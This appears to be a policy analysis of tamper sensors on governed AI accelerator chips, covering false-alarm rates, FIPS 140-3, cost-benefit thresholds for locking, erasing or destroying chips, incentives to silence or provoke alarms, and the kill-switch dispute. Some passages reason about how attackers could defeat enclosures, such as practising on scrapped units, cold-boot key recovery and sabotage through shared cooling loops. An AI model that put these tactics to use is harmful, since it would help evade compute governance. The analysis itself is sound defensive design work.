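The signing keys also need protection. A thief who obtained enough of them could unlock every chip, so Petrie recommends using different keys for different batches. If someone destroyed all the copies, the reversible lock would become permanent, and every accelerator that relied on those keys would stop when its allowance ran out. To prevent this, Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places.

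Owners will also want a limit on how long a lock can last, since without one a regulator could close a data center by never sending an inspector. But if a chip unlocked automatically after, say, ten days without an inspection, an owner who had tampered with it would only need to delay the inspector. It would be better to give the regulator a deadline for inspecting the chip. If the deadline passed without an inspection, the case would go to an independent panel that could order one. Where the evidence of tampering was weak, the panel could also grant the owner short licences in the meantime, perhaps for one day each, to limit the harm if its judgment turned out to be wrong.

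The panel would need the sensor logs, and the owner should see them too, because it is hard to contest an alarm without knowing which sensor raised it. Petrie's 2025 design does not cover how authorizers reach their decisions, but it does limit who can act as one, because the factory builds the authorizers' public keys into the circuits and nobody can change them later. A panel whose key is missing could rule in the owner's favor and still be unable to start the chip, so governments would have to agree on an appeals process before the factory makes the first chip.

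## False alarms and what each response costs

Whether a harsh tamper response is worth the risk of setting it off by accident depends on how often false alarms and real attacks occur, and how much damage an attack would do.

### What sets off a false alarm

Many of the hazards arise before the chip is installed. In the installation manual for the 4769, the HSM card that never works again once it erases its device key, IBM tells travelers to pack the card to protect it from vibration, hard knocks, crushing, bending and piercing objects. The manual doesn't give the force that would trip a sensor, but a flexed board could plausibly crack a track in the mesh, and one broken track is enough to trigger the tamper response.

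In *Tamper Resistance*, Anderson considers temperature a worse problem than vibration, power transients or electromagnetic interference. Aircraft holds can get as cold as −40 °C, and some of the security modules his group bought on eBay were dead on arrival. IBM allows the 4769 to travel at −34 to +60 °C, so the coldest holds are outside its limits. The original packaging therefore includes foam and bags of isothermal gel, which slow temperature changes. Shippers have to bring the gel to room temperature first. IBM recommends the same packing for a card that someone might leave in a parked vehicle.

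The storage limits are narrower, at +1 to +60 °C. A card could survive a flight at −30 °C and then fall below the storage minimum in an unheated warehouse just below freezing.

IBM's assurances end at these limits, and the sensors presumably trip somewhere beyond them. IBM's *PCIe Cryptographic Coprocessor (FC EJ27 and FC EJ28; CCIN 4765)* gives the actual trip points for an older card, the 4765, which permanently disables itself below about −38 °C (±3 °C) or above +90 °C (±2 °C). With that tolerance, one card might survive being held at −40 °C while another from the same batch fails at −35 °C. The still older 4764 was more delicate. IBM set its lower shipping limit at −15 °C and warned that going outside the limits could trip its sensors and leave it permanently inoperable.

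Designers can't ignore the cold, because chilled memory keeps its contents for longer after losing power. Anderson reports that below about −20 °C, ordinary static memory can hold data for several seconds, which may give a thief time to recover a key. But a temperature sensor can't distinguish deliberate chilling from cold during air transport.

Once the chip is running, heat is the bigger risk. The 4769 draws at most about 23 watts and still needs a steady flow of air over its secure module. An Nvidia B200 can give off about 50 times as much heat, so a failed pump or fan could heat an accelerator's enclosure very quickly. Power supplies also malfunction. The Thales Luna USB HSM 7 monitors a 5-volt supply, and it halts if the voltage falls to about 3.9 volts and registers a soft tamper if it rises to about 5.7 volts.

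Maintenance can also cause false alarms. The IBM 4769 runs its protected memory from two coin batteries, and removing either one without backup power can erase the device key. A technician must therefore keep the card powered through a USB cable while changing the batteries. IBM doesn't sell a kit for the job. If a governed chip used the same arrangement and its batteries lasted five years, a fleet of 100,000 would need 20,000 battery changes a year. At an illustrative rate of one mistake per thousand changes, the owner would lose 20 accelerators a year.

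According to Anderson, better HSMs had moved batteries and other serviceable parts outside the protected core by about 2000. Batteries can then be replaced without opening the core, but a faulty memory chip or a leaking cooling pipe may still be inside the enclosure. Repairing it then registers as an attack, as repairs did on the iPhones that displayed Error 53.

The Luna USB module avoids some of these problems by detecting tampering only when it is powered on. Its battery runs the clock and has no effect on the keys, so a cold cargo hold or flat battery can't erase them. While the module is unplugged, it relies on epoxy over the sensitive components. A governed chip could not rely on epoxy alone, since its owner can unplug it and work on it for months.

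A reasonable compromise might be to keep the sensors running in transit but allow them only to record an event or lock the chip. An inspector could check the chip on arrival, install its keys and then arm the harsher responses. The chip would hold few secrets to steal in transit, but someone could still alter the hardware, and the inspector might miss the change.

### What FIPS 140-3 requires

FIPS 140-3, the current version of the FIPS 140 standard, does not require a device to destroy its keys when it gets cold. It recognizes two ways of dealing with abnormal temperatures and voltages. One is environmental failure protection, in which circuits in the device detect the condition and respond. The other is environmental failure testing, in which a laboratory takes the device outside its normal range to check that it remains secure.

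According to atsec's *FIPS 140-3 vs 140-2* (2024), a presentation by a testing laboratory, a device at Level 3 needs either circuits that protect it against abnormal voltage and temperature or testing that shows it stays secure under those conditions. At Level 4, the highest, it must have the protection circuits and withstand faults induced by an attacker.

A device may shut down or zeroize when its temperature or voltage is too low or too high. *CMVP Security Policy Requirements* (Schaffer, 2020) includes a table in which manufacturers state which response each of these four conditions triggers. The revised version, *Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP) Security Policy Requirements* (Hawes, Calis and Crombie, 2023), keeps that choice. Manufacturers must also publish the temperature range, and a device that zeroizes must erase all its unprotected secrets.

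A device that switches itself off in a cold truck and starts normally when it warms up can satisfy the environmental rule. The Luna USB module halts at 0 °C and 70 °C, give or take 2 degrees, and only logs warnings for milder events. IBM chose to be stricter at the extremes. Its 4769 earned its Level 4 rating under FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard, and *Certificate #4079* from NIST, the US standards agency, now lists that validation as historical. The details are still changing, and NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* includes new guidance on environmental testing from November 20, 2026.

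Shutdown suits a governed chip because an accelerator that is off cannot train anything. But only the accelerator should shut down. If the tamper sensors shut down too, an attacker could disable them by putting the chip in a cold room.

### How rare is rare?

O'Gara and colleagues warn that false alarms from tamper-responsive enclosures could interfere with training. Even if they are rare for any one chip, they could cause operational problems in a cluster of thousands. Petrie and Aarne list a low false-alarm rate among the design goals for flexHEG, but don't set a target. Neither paper gives a measured rate for an accelerator enclosure, and IBM's manual doesn't give one for the 4769.

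Measuring a low rate takes a lot of hardware. If a group of devices runs without a single false alarm, a standard statistical rule gives the testing needed to be 95% confident that the true rate is below some value:

*device-years of testing ≈ 3 ÷ yearly false-alarm rate*

To show that fewer than one chip in a thousand raises a false alarm each year, a manufacturer would need about 3,000 device-years of testing. That could mean testing 3,000 enclosures for a year or 12,000 for three months. A single prototype that ran for ten days without a false alarm could still have a true rate of about 100 false alarms a year.

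The test units would also have to experience realistic conditions. Three thousand enclosures in one well-run hall would reveal little about winter shipping.

### An illustrative fleet

The following example uses invented but plausible figures, including the price of the accelerator:

| Assumption | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Accelerators in the fleet | 100,000 |
| Price of each | $40,000 |
| Chance that a given chip raises a false alarm in a year | 0.1% |
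| Real attacks per year, each on one chip | 1 |
| Chance that the sensors detect an attack | 90% |

In an average year, this fleet has 100 false alarms and 0.9 true ones. The chance that any given alarm is real is therefore:

*p = 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 100) ≈ 0.9%*

The sensors in this example detect nine in ten attacks, and 99.9% of chips have no false alarm during the year. Even so, more than 99% of alarms are false, because so few of the chips are attacked.

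If every alarm destroyed the chip, false alarms would waste $4 million a year, or 0.1% of the fleet's $4 billion price. Petrie and Aarne guess that governance hardware could typically add 1–2% to costs before it became a significant burden, or about 5% if regulations required it. Ordinary hardware faults would probably put more accelerators out of action than these false alarms would.

An owner might therefore be able to afford automatic destruction. Whether it would be worth the money is a separate matter.

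### When a response is worth its cost

Let *B* be the loss that a response prevents if the alarm is real, and *C* the cost of the response if the alarm is false. The expected benefit of responding is *p* × *B*, and the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*. Responding is worthwhile if:

*p × B > (1 − p) × C*

Dividing both sides by *p* gives the smallest loss that justifies the response:

*B > C × (1 − p) ÷ p*

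In the example fleet, (1 − *p*) ÷ *p* is 100 ÷ 0.9, or about 111. The response has to prevent a loss at least 111 times as large as the cost of a false alarm:

| Response | Illustrative cost if the alarm is false | Loss it must prevent if the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the chip | $100 | $11,000 |
| Erase its keys, then issue new ones | $500 | $56,000 |
| Destroy the accelerator | $40,000 | $4.4 million |

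The two smaller cost estimates are probably too low. An inspector who works at the data center might check a seal and some camera footage for $100, but one who has to fly in would cost more. If re-keying meant sending the chip back to a trusted factory, it might cost $5,000, and the loss the response must prevent to be worthwhile would rise to about $556,000.

There is a simpler way to get the same thresholds: divide the yearly cost of false alarms by the number of real attacks that the sensors catch. For destruction, that is $4 million ÷ 0.9, or $4.4 million. In this form, it is easy to see what happens when attacks become more common:

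| Chips attacked per year | Chance that an alarm is real | Loss that justifies destroying a chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | $4.4 million |
| 10 | 8% | $440,000 |
| 100 | 47% | $44,000 |
| 1,000 | 90% | $4,400 |

One ungoverned accelerator is worth roughly $40,000 to whoever gets to use it, although the harm to everyone else could be greater. Destruction is therefore hard to justify by the value of the computing alone at one attack a year, but easy to justify at 1,000 attacks a year, because most alarms are then real. Designers have to choose the response years before anyone knows which row of the table applies.

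Other evidence can also change the odds that a particular alarm is real. Suppose a mesh track breaks in a chip that has been sitting in its rack, just after the nearest camera lost its picture. If that combination is 50 times as likely to accompany an attack as a false alarm, the odds rise from 0.9 to 45 real alarms per 100 false ones, which is a 31% chance that this alarm is real. Destroying the chip would then be justified if it prevented a loss of at least about $89,000. A sealed chip has no access to the camera's status, however. Inspection is useful largely because someone can find out whether the alarm is real before anything expensive happens.

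The rule also assumes that one party cares about both sides of the inequality. In practice, the owner pays for false alarms, while the public may suffer most of the harm from a real attack. A regulator that never pays for a ruined accelerator will tend to choose a harsh response, and an owner will argue for a mild one. Making the regulator compensate owners for proven false alarms would give it a reason to consider both the owner's losses and the public harm.

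### Comparing each response with a milder one

So far, each response has competed only with ignoring the alarm. This makes harsh responses look better than they are, because a milder response might have prevented most of the same loss. The fairer test uses only the differences:

*p × (extra loss prevented) > (1 − p) × (extra cost if the alarm is false)*

The next table applies this to the example fleet. It assumes that an accelerator loses its value evenly over four years, or about $27 a day, and that a lock lasts three days. The figures are again illustrative.

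| Step | Extra cost if the alarm is false | Extra loss it must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| From ignoring the alarm to inspecting the chip | $100 | $11,000 |
| From inspecting a running chip to locking it first | $80 | $8,900 |
| From locking the chip to erasing its keys as well | $500 | $56,000 |
| From erasing the keys to destroying the accelerator | $39,400 | $4.4 million |

Locking the chip adds little to the cost of an inspection. Erasing the keys costs more, but it may be the only step that finishes before an intruder can copy them. Disabling the hardware costs almost 80 times as much as erasing the keys. It gives no further protection to keys that the chip has already erased, so it is worth the cost only if denying the attacker a working accelerator justifies it.

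Suppose a real attack would cause a loss of $10 million. Destruction easily passes the test when compared with doing nothing. But if a lock would prevent 90% of that loss, destruction could prevent at most another $1 million, far below the $4.4 million needed to pass, so the lock is the better choice. If the lock would prevent only half the loss, destruction could prevent up to another $5 million and would just pass.

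For a $10 million loss, destruction is better than the lock only if the lock has at least a 44% chance of failing, but for a $100 million loss the threshold is 4.4%. How long the lock has to hold is therefore crucial. A lock that can keep an intruder out for three days is adequate if an inspector arrives on the second day, but nearly worthless if the owner has expelled the inspectors.

### When many chips trip at once

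The example fleet's 100 false alarms are spread evenly over the year, but a shared fault could set off thousands in an afternoon. Suppose a cooling failure overheats 10,000 chips. If the response is to destroy them, the owner loses $400 million, as much as ordinary false alarms would cost in a century. Even if this happened once every 20 years, it would add $20 million to the average yearly cost. The loss needed to justify automatic destruction would rise from $4.4 million to about $27 million.

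The average yearly cost also understates the damage false alarms can do. A large company could absorb $4 million a year but might not survive losing a tenth of its accelerators in a day. Insurers would presumably want to know how many chips share a cooling loop, because one fault in the loop could trigger false alarms in all of them.

False alarms do less damage when the response is milder. Issuing new keys to 10,000 chips at $500 each would cost $5 million, and inspecting them all at $100 each would cost $1 million. The delay would cost more than the inspections. Ten inspectors who each checked 50 chips a day would need 20 days, and the locked chips would lose about $2.7 million of their value while they waited. The verifier could instead inspect a random sample and unlock the rest if the sample showed no tampering, but this could miss a single tampered chip.

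A person who saw 10,000 temperature alarms from one building would suspect the cooling system, but an isolated chip has no information about the other alarms. The safest design is probably to shut down the accelerator when it overheats, as FIPS 140-3 permits, and to reserve erasure or destruction for signs that a cooling failure would be unlikely to produce. Shutting down also removes the main source of heat, so the temperature may never reach a threshold that triggers a more drastic response.

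### Many chips in one enclosure

A secure enclosure may surround a whole rack. Nvidia's NVL72 rack, for example, holds 72 accelerators, so destroying everything in its enclosure would cost about $2.9 million.

This need not change the average annual loss. The example fleet would fit in about 1,400 of these enclosures. If each enclosure had the same 0.1% false-alarm rate as a single chip, the fleet would have about 1.4 false alarms a year and lose the same $4 million, but in fewer and larger losses.

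A rack-sized enclosure has more wall to monitor, though, and more components that can fail. If its false-alarm rate grew in proportion to the number of chips, about 7% of the enclosures would trip each year, costing the owner roughly $280 million, or 7% of the fleet's price. Designers would need to know how the false-alarm rate grows with enclosure size before they wired a rack to a destructive response.

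Repairs also get harder. Petrie and Aarne point out that an enclosure with more accelerators is more likely to contain one that fails or needs maintenance, but that for security it would be best never to reopen it. If 5% of accelerators failed each year (another illustrative figure), only about one rack in 40 would get through the year with all 72 working.

One suggestion is to include spare accelerators and leave broken ones in place. This would be easier in the NVL72, where the accelerators connect through a central hub, than in Google's grid of TPUs, where a dead chip disrupts the routes between its neighbors. Spares raise the price of the rack but reduce how often someone has to open it and explain the reason for doing so.

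### Lost training time

A large training run divides its work among thousands of accelerators that have to stay synchronized. If one stops, the rest usually wait while operators replace it and restart from the last saved copy of the model. The cost of a false alarm that stops a chip therefore depends on the size of the run as well as the price of the chip.

If the example fleet lost its value evenly over four years, it would lose $1 billion a year, or about $114,000 an hour. Suppose all 100,000 chips are working on one run when a false alarm stops one of them. The run loses 15 minutes of unsaved work and takes another 15 minutes to restart. That half hour costs about $57,000, which is more than the price of the chip that stopped.

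Locking one chip in the middle of this run costs more than 700 times the $80 it seemed to cost. Destroying the chip would cost $97,000 in total, so locking it instead would avoid less than half of that cost. To justify an immediate lock, the loss prevented would have to exceed about $6.3 million. With 100 false alarms a year, the run would stop about once every four days.

Few jobs would use the whole fleet, and the cost falls in proportion to the number of chips used. In a run with 10,000 chips, the same half hour would cost $5,700. The owner can also reduce the cost by keeping spare chips ready and saving the model more often.

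A designer could also let a suspect chip keep working until the training run's next checkpoint and then lock it, so that the run would lose only the time it took to restart. A half-hour delay matters little if the concern is months of forbidden training. But it could give an intruder time to copy a key, so the chip would still have to erase exposed secrets at once. If it needed those secrets to communicate with the rest of the cluster, the run would stop anyway.

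### Requiring two sensors to agree

Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring two sensors to trip before the chip responds. Suppose each type of sensor raises 100 false alarms a year across the fleet. If those false alarms were completely independent, both sensors in the same chip would raise false alarms within an hour of each other about once in 44,000 years.

That number is too low because some causes affect both sensors, and those causes soon account for most joint false alarms. Cold, for example, changes the resistance of a mesh and weakens the battery that powers its monitoring circuit, so it may set off both the mesh alarm and the low-voltage alarm when nobody has touched the device. The fleet will have about ten joint false alarms a year if one false alarm in ten has a cause that trips both sensors, and about 50 if half do.

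Copies of the same sensor help least against false alarms. IBM says its newer 4770 runs two pairs of processors in lock step and compares their results at every cycle. Comparing two processors can catch a random error in one of them. But two identical thermometers in a cold crate will both correctly read a low temperature, so comparing them won't prevent a false alarm.

Requiring both sensors to agree makes the chip miss more attacks. If each sensor independently detects 90% of attacks, both detect only 81%, so the share missed rises from 10% to 19%. Letting either sensor trigger the response cuts missed attacks to 1% but causes nearly twice as many false alarms as one sensor alone. A third option is to install three sensors and respond when any two agree.

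The table compares these rules for the example fleet, assuming that one false alarm in ten has a cause that trips every sensor in the chip.

| Rule | False alarms per year | Attacks detected | Loss that justifies destroying a chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 100 | 90% | $4.4 million |
| Both of two sensors | 10 | 81% | $490,000 |
| Either of two sensors | 190 | 99% | $7.7 million |
| Any two of three sensors | 10 | 97% | $410,000 |

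Requiring two of three sensors to agree looks best, and the extra sensor would probably cost little compared with a $40,000 accelerator. But the detection figures also assume that sensors miss attacks independently. An attack that gets past one sensor may well get past another of the same kind, in which case adding sensors helps less than the table indicates.

Whether requiring two sensors to agree is worth the extra missed attacks depends on the response. If the response is destructive, requiring agreement would save 90 accelerators each year, worth $3.6 million, but miss 0.09 more attacks than a single sensor would. That is a good trade unless an attack would cause a loss of more than $40 million. If the response is a $100 inspection, requiring agreement would save only $9,000 a year, which is a bad trade if an attack would cause a loss of more than $100,000.

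It therefore makes sense for a chip to have different rules for different responses. One sensor could be enough to report an event or lock the chip, while destruction would require a second sensor with different weaknesses to trigger as well. A light sensor would pair well with a mesh, because a cold cargo hold could set off the mesh but the inside of a sealed enclosure would stay dark.

This conflicts with some advice on stopping attackers, such as Petrie and Aarne's proposal for independent triggers. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using several anti-tamper methods that cross-check and trigger each other, which would prevent an attacker from studying each one separately. Cross-checking could reduce false alarms, but if every method can trigger all the others, one faulty sensor can set off the chip's harshest response.

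## Incentives to defeat sensors, provoke alarms or conceal them

The false alarms considered so far were accidents. People can also set off an alarm on purpose, switch off a sensor, or choose not to report that a chip has tripped. Their reasons depend on what the chip does when it trips and who bears the loss.

| Response | Who gains from a silent sensor | Who gains from a false alarm | Who gains if nobody reports the alarm |
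|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the keys | A thief who wants to copy them | An owner seeking new credentials for an altered chip; a rival who wants the chip to stop attesting | Staff who caused it; an owner who would have to explain it |
| Disable the accelerator | An owner who wants to remove the rules, or just to avoid losing the chip | A saboteur; an owner whose old chip is insured for the price of a new one | Staff who fear blame; a manufacturer that would owe a replacement |
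| Record and report | An owner breaking the rules | The same owner, if inspectors learn to ignore alarms | The owner; a manufacturer worried about sales; a regulator that would have to act |
| Lock until inspection | An owner with a deadline | A rival who wants delay; a regulator who wants access | Staff who can restart the chip quietly |

### What each party wants

An owner who plans to break the rules wants the sensors silent whatever response they trigger. An honest owner may also want them silent if a mistake could destroy hardware. Suppose a technician has to replace a pump in an NVL72 rack, and tripping the enclosure's tamper sensors would destroy about $2.9 million worth of accelerators. If the job has a one-in-a-thousand chance of tripping them (an illustrative figure), the owner expects to lose $2,900 each time and could avoid that by turning the sensors off for an hour. If tripping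 them led only to a $100 inspection, the expected loss would be ten cents.

Unless the enclosure also protects their own model weights, owners gain little from leaving the sensors on, because the harm from a forbidden training run falls mostly on other people. Honest owners would therefore ask for a way to turn the sensors off, and once technicians have one, dishonest owners have it too. A safer compromise might be a maintenance mode that needs the verifier's signature, lasts a few hours and disarms only the destructive response, while the sensors keep recording.

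The operator's staff do not own the chips, so they probably worry more about blame and deadlines. A technician who disables an accelerator by cracking a mesh track can hide the cause by reporting an ordinary hardware fault. Staff are also the most likely to expose an employer's tampering, and Petrie and Aarne include whistleblower incentives among the outside checks on governed chips. But a large enough reward could tempt someone to stage tampering.

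The manufacturer's interests depend on who pays for replacements. If the owner of the example fleet pays, 100 false alarms a year would lead it to buy $4 million of new accelerators. A manufacturer that had to supply them free would prefer less sensitive sensors. In either case, the manufacturer would not welcome reports of real tampering, since they suggest that the enclosure is weak or that the chips went to the wrong customer.

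On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he did not believe Nvidia had supplied restricted chips to buyers it thought were passing them on to China. If a company is liable only for what it believed, it has a reason not to collect sensor data that might change that belief. Nvidia does collect some, and Huang cited its Fleet Intelligence tool as a defense against smuggling, but added that no company can stop smuggling alone.

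Manufacturers could also benefit from governed chips. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable monitoring might make governments less inclined to extend export controls to more countries, which would leave companies with more customers. Monitoring could also help a company enforce its terms of service, for instance against customers who link gaming GPUs together to train AI models.

A regulator also has mixed motives. Silent sensors look like compliance and create no work. But a false alarm can justify entering a data center that inspectors would otherwise have no reason to visit, and under a treaty those inspectors may work for a rival state. That state may also conceal a real alarm if reporting it would ruin a negotiation.

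A hostile third party, such as a foreign intelligence service, wants to keep the sensors from raising an alarm if it is trying to steal something, but it may want to trigger as many alarms as possible if it is trying to do damage.

### The attacker's sum

Suppose someone is trying to turn governed chips into ungoverned ones. Each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, and each failure destroys a chip worth *V*. One success takes 1/*s* attempts on average, and all but one of those fail, so:

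*expected loss per success = V × (1 − s) ÷ s*

If an attack succeeds on *s* = 10% of chips and each chip costs *V* = $40,000 (both figures are illustrative), the attacker ruins nine chips, worth $360,000, for each one that survives. With the surviving chip's price included, the attack pays only if an ungoverned accelerator is worth more than $400,000 to the attacker. That would deter a company that just wants cheap computing, but hardly a thief who needs only one success to steal model weights that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

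The loss is far smaller if a failed attempt costs only a key, which the example fleet's owner can replace for $500:

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Loss per success if failure destroys the chip | Loss per success if failure costs a key |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $3.96 million | $49,500 |
| 10% | $360,000 | $4,500 |
| 50% | $40,000 | $500 |
| 90% | $4,400 | $56 |

Even the values in the last column may be too high. If the accelerator runs without its keys, an attacker who only wants to compute is no worse off after losing them.

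A covert adversary has more at stake, because each failure leaves a chip that someone has to explain. If each failure also carries a 10% chance of a $1 million penalty, its expected cost increases by $100,000. At *s* = 10%, the loss per success then rises to about $905,000 with key erasure and $1.26 million with destruction. Key erasure backed by a credible penalty would therefore deter this attacker more than destruction without one.

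All these figures assume that *s* stays constant, but attackers learn. Petrie and Aarne list the success rate, along with equipment, time and the cost of each modification, among the factors that limit how far a state could scale up physical attacks. Practice can raise that rate cheaply because the accelerator inside the enclosure can be dead. Only the enclosure and its sensors have to work, since the team just needs to see whether the alarm goes off.

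Suppose the team buys 200 scrapped units at $2,000 each, for a total of $400,000, and practicing on them until all are ruined raises its success rate from 10% to 90%. If the team then wants 10,000 ungoverned accelerators, it can expect to lose about $45 million, including the cost of practice, compared with $3.6 billion if it hadn't practiced. A verifier could make this harder by taking custody of scrapped chips with their enclosures still on, and manufacturers could avoid using the same enclosure on cheaper products.

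O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying the designs, perhaps by building key parts in reconfigurable logic, so that a method that works on one design opens only a fraction of all chips. They also point out that a new generation of accelerators arrives about every two years, and attackers have to start again if each generation fixes the old flaws. In the example, practicing on four designs instead of one would add just $1.2 million to the $45 million cost, so variety would have to deter attackers mainly by slowing them down.

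It is plausible that someone could repeat a physical modification on many chips. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for AI use in data centers, though the workers did not have to defeat tamper sensors.

### Who should pay for mistakes

Different rules could give owners less reason to disable sensors or hide alarms, but most create their own moral hazard, because people take less care to prevent losses they no longer bear.

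Treating a dead sensor as an alarm removes the benefit of switching it off. But sensors often go silent for innocent reasons. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, notes that the largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a missing signal does not reliably indicate tampering. If the owner pays for every resulting inspection, the manufacturer has little reason to make sensors that last, and the verifier has little reason to check whether a rack is merely idle. The rule suits a lock or an inspection much better than automatic destruction, which would ruin a $40,000 accelerator when its sensor wore out.

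Another remedy is to replace any chip whose tamper sensor trips, provided the owner returns it for inspection. An honest owner would then have no reason to hide the alarm. But if a three-year-old accelerator is worth $10,000 and its replacement $40,000, an owner could gain $30,000 by setting off the sensor deliberately, for example by dropping the chip. Paying the owner only the old chip's current value would remove that profit.

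Replacement also helps attackers who can pass off failed attempts as accidents. If inspectors accept the excuse 80% of the time, each failure costs the attacker only $8,000 on average, and the loss per success at *s* = 10% drops from $360,000 to $72,000. Replacement therefore depends on inspectors being able to tell attacks from accidents, which is harder if the tamper response destroys the evidence.

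Insurance would spread the cost. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% a year, an insurer would expect to pay claims of about $40 per chip per year, and it would charge more than that to cover overhead and the risk that thousands of chips trip together. Insured owners might spend less on careful shipping, so the insurer would probably make them bear part of each loss. Because the insurer pays for false alarms but not for attacks that the sensors miss, it would favor less sensitive sensors. It might also refuse to cover hostile acts by states, leaving the owner and insurer to argue over who set off the alarm.

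Under shared liability, the owner, manufacturer and regulator would each pay part of the cost of a false alarm. Although this seems fair when nobody can tell whether rough handling, a faulty sensor or an overly strict threshold was responsible, each party gains only part of the benefit from preventing false alarms. Suppose a $30 improvement to each enclosure would halve the false-alarm rate, saving $80 in replacements per chip over four years. A manufacturer that paid for all the replacements would make the improvement, but one that paid a third of the cost would not, because it would save only about $27.

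The cost of a false alarm should probably fall on whoever caused it, and be split only when inspectors can't find the cause. The owner would pay for careless handling, the manufacturer for defective sensors, and the regulator for alarms caused by a threshold it had insisted on. The owner should still bear a small share of every loss, and should receive nothing for a chip it fails to return. None of this gives anyone a reason to catch more real attacks, so penalties for tampering would still have to provide that incentive.

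### Sabotage through the alarm

If chips automatically destroy themselves when they detect tampering, a saboteur only has to trip the sensors that a thief would have to get past. Every clumsy attempt to open a chip would then do $40,000 of damage. If heat alone triggered the response, anyone able to overheat a cooling loop shared by 10,000 chips could destroy $400 million worth of accelerators.

The damage an intruder could do by triggering tamper responses should be compared with what the same intruder could do to ordinary hardware. A person with a hammer and an hour in a data center can wreck a few dozen accelerators whether or not they have tamper sensors, and ordinary accelerators usually shut down when they overheat. The added risk comes from triggers that reach many chips at once.

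Saboteurs can exploit milder responses too, though they would mostly cause delays. A few extra stoppages might not attract attention. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 Nvidia H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or almost nine times a day. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. If a saboteur locked one chip a day in a run like that, the stoppages could be mistaken for ordinary hardware failures.

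Petrie and Aarne warn that attackers could use the governance hardware itself for sabotage, because a single compromised guarantee processor could disrupt a chip's use. They also worry that states involved in design or manufacturing might plant backdoors triggered by a signal or a timer. Such a backdoor might disable accelerators openly, or introduce unpredictable errors that slow a rival's research, as the Stuxnet malware quietly damaged Iranian centrifuges. O'Gara and colleagues add that a monitoring agency with the power to restrict chips becomes a target for attackers even if it never misuses that power.

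One defense is to install three guarantee processors and let the majority decide, an option that Petrie and Aarne mention. One compromised processor could then not trigger or block a response by itself. But three copies of the same design could all contain the same backdoor, and three different designs would cost more and give auditors more to check.

Designers can also keep the trigger local, as in the flexHEG design, so that a hacker who takes over the regulator's network can't destroy the fleet. But the verifier then can't disable a chip it knows is stolen. A local trigger also doesn't protect against a planted timer.

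A rate limit would cap the damage. For example, a hall might permit ten destructive responses an hour and lock any other chips whose sensors trip. An attacker could exploit this by deliberately sacrificing ten accelerators, worth $400,000 in total, and then working on the rest, which would only lock. Spread over 1,000 chips, the loss is $400 each. The chips would also need to share a trustworthy count of how many had already destroyed themselves, so the response circuit would need the outside connection that a local trigger is supposed to avoid.

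Making the first step reversible is probably the most useful defense against sabotage. The chip erases exposed keys at once and locks, then destroys itself only if a different kind of sensor confirms the intrusion. This gives the intruder some time with an intact accelerator, which may be enough for a state that has prepared its method in advance. A locked chip could limit that time by destroying itself unless the verifier cancels the alarm within a day, but a saboteur could then destroy chips by setting off their alarms and cutting the network cable so that the verifier can't cancel them.

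### The kill-switch dispute

Governments and companies have argued about functions that disable chips mostly without mentioning tamper sensors. They worry that a foreign government, or someone who has hacked it, could switch off chips remotely.

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, an accelerator Nvidia developed to comply with US export rules. According to TRT World (2025), the CAC said that "serious security issues with Nvidia's computing chips have been exposed". It said US AI experts had claimed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were already mature, and it cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. The CAC did not name the experts, and Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors giving anyone remote access or control (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen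 Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*).

A summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) puts the likely maximum fine for a company at 500,000 yuan, which is trivial for Nvidia. The bigger threat was a formal cybersecurity review. After the US memory maker Micron failed one in 2023, some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its products. By August 12, 2025, Chinese authorities had sent notices discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Suspicion may have reduced Nvidia's sales even without public proof of a shutdown function, although Beijing also wanted to promote Chinese chips.

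Nvidia set out its own position that August in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, where Reber wrote that "NVIDIA GPUs do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." Reber argues that such controls would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" because they create a single point of failure. Phone owners can choose whether to use remote wipe, but a hardwired kill switch would be "a permanent flaw beyond user control". Reber compares building one in to a car dealership keeping a remote control for the parking brake after selling the car.

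Reber cites the Clipper chip as a historical example. The US National Security Agency introduced it in 1993 to encrypt communications while preserving government access. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an AT&T researcher revealed a major design flaw the following year, and only one commercial phone ever used the chip. The Center fears that attackers could hijack a disabling function in AI chips and shut down the systems that depend on them. Since Americans buy the same chips, those systems could include US hospitals and critical infrastructure.

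Supporters of the Chip Security Act, the US bill against chip smuggling, reply that they aren't asking for backdoors, kill switches or spyware. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* answers Nvidia's slogan against all three with "Neither do we" and maintains that the bill explicitly forbids them. But the wording it cites only bars anyone from construing the bill as requiring them, which is weaker than a ban. The suspicion also had some basis. Before introducing the House bill with Bill Huizenga, Representative Bill Foster planned rules to keep chips from booting without a proper export license, according to Reuters.

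The Semiconductor Industry Association also questioned in 2026 whether the bill's tracking requirements were feasible. Foster recalls Nvidia's representatives saying privately, "yeah, of course we can do this," but never putting it in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

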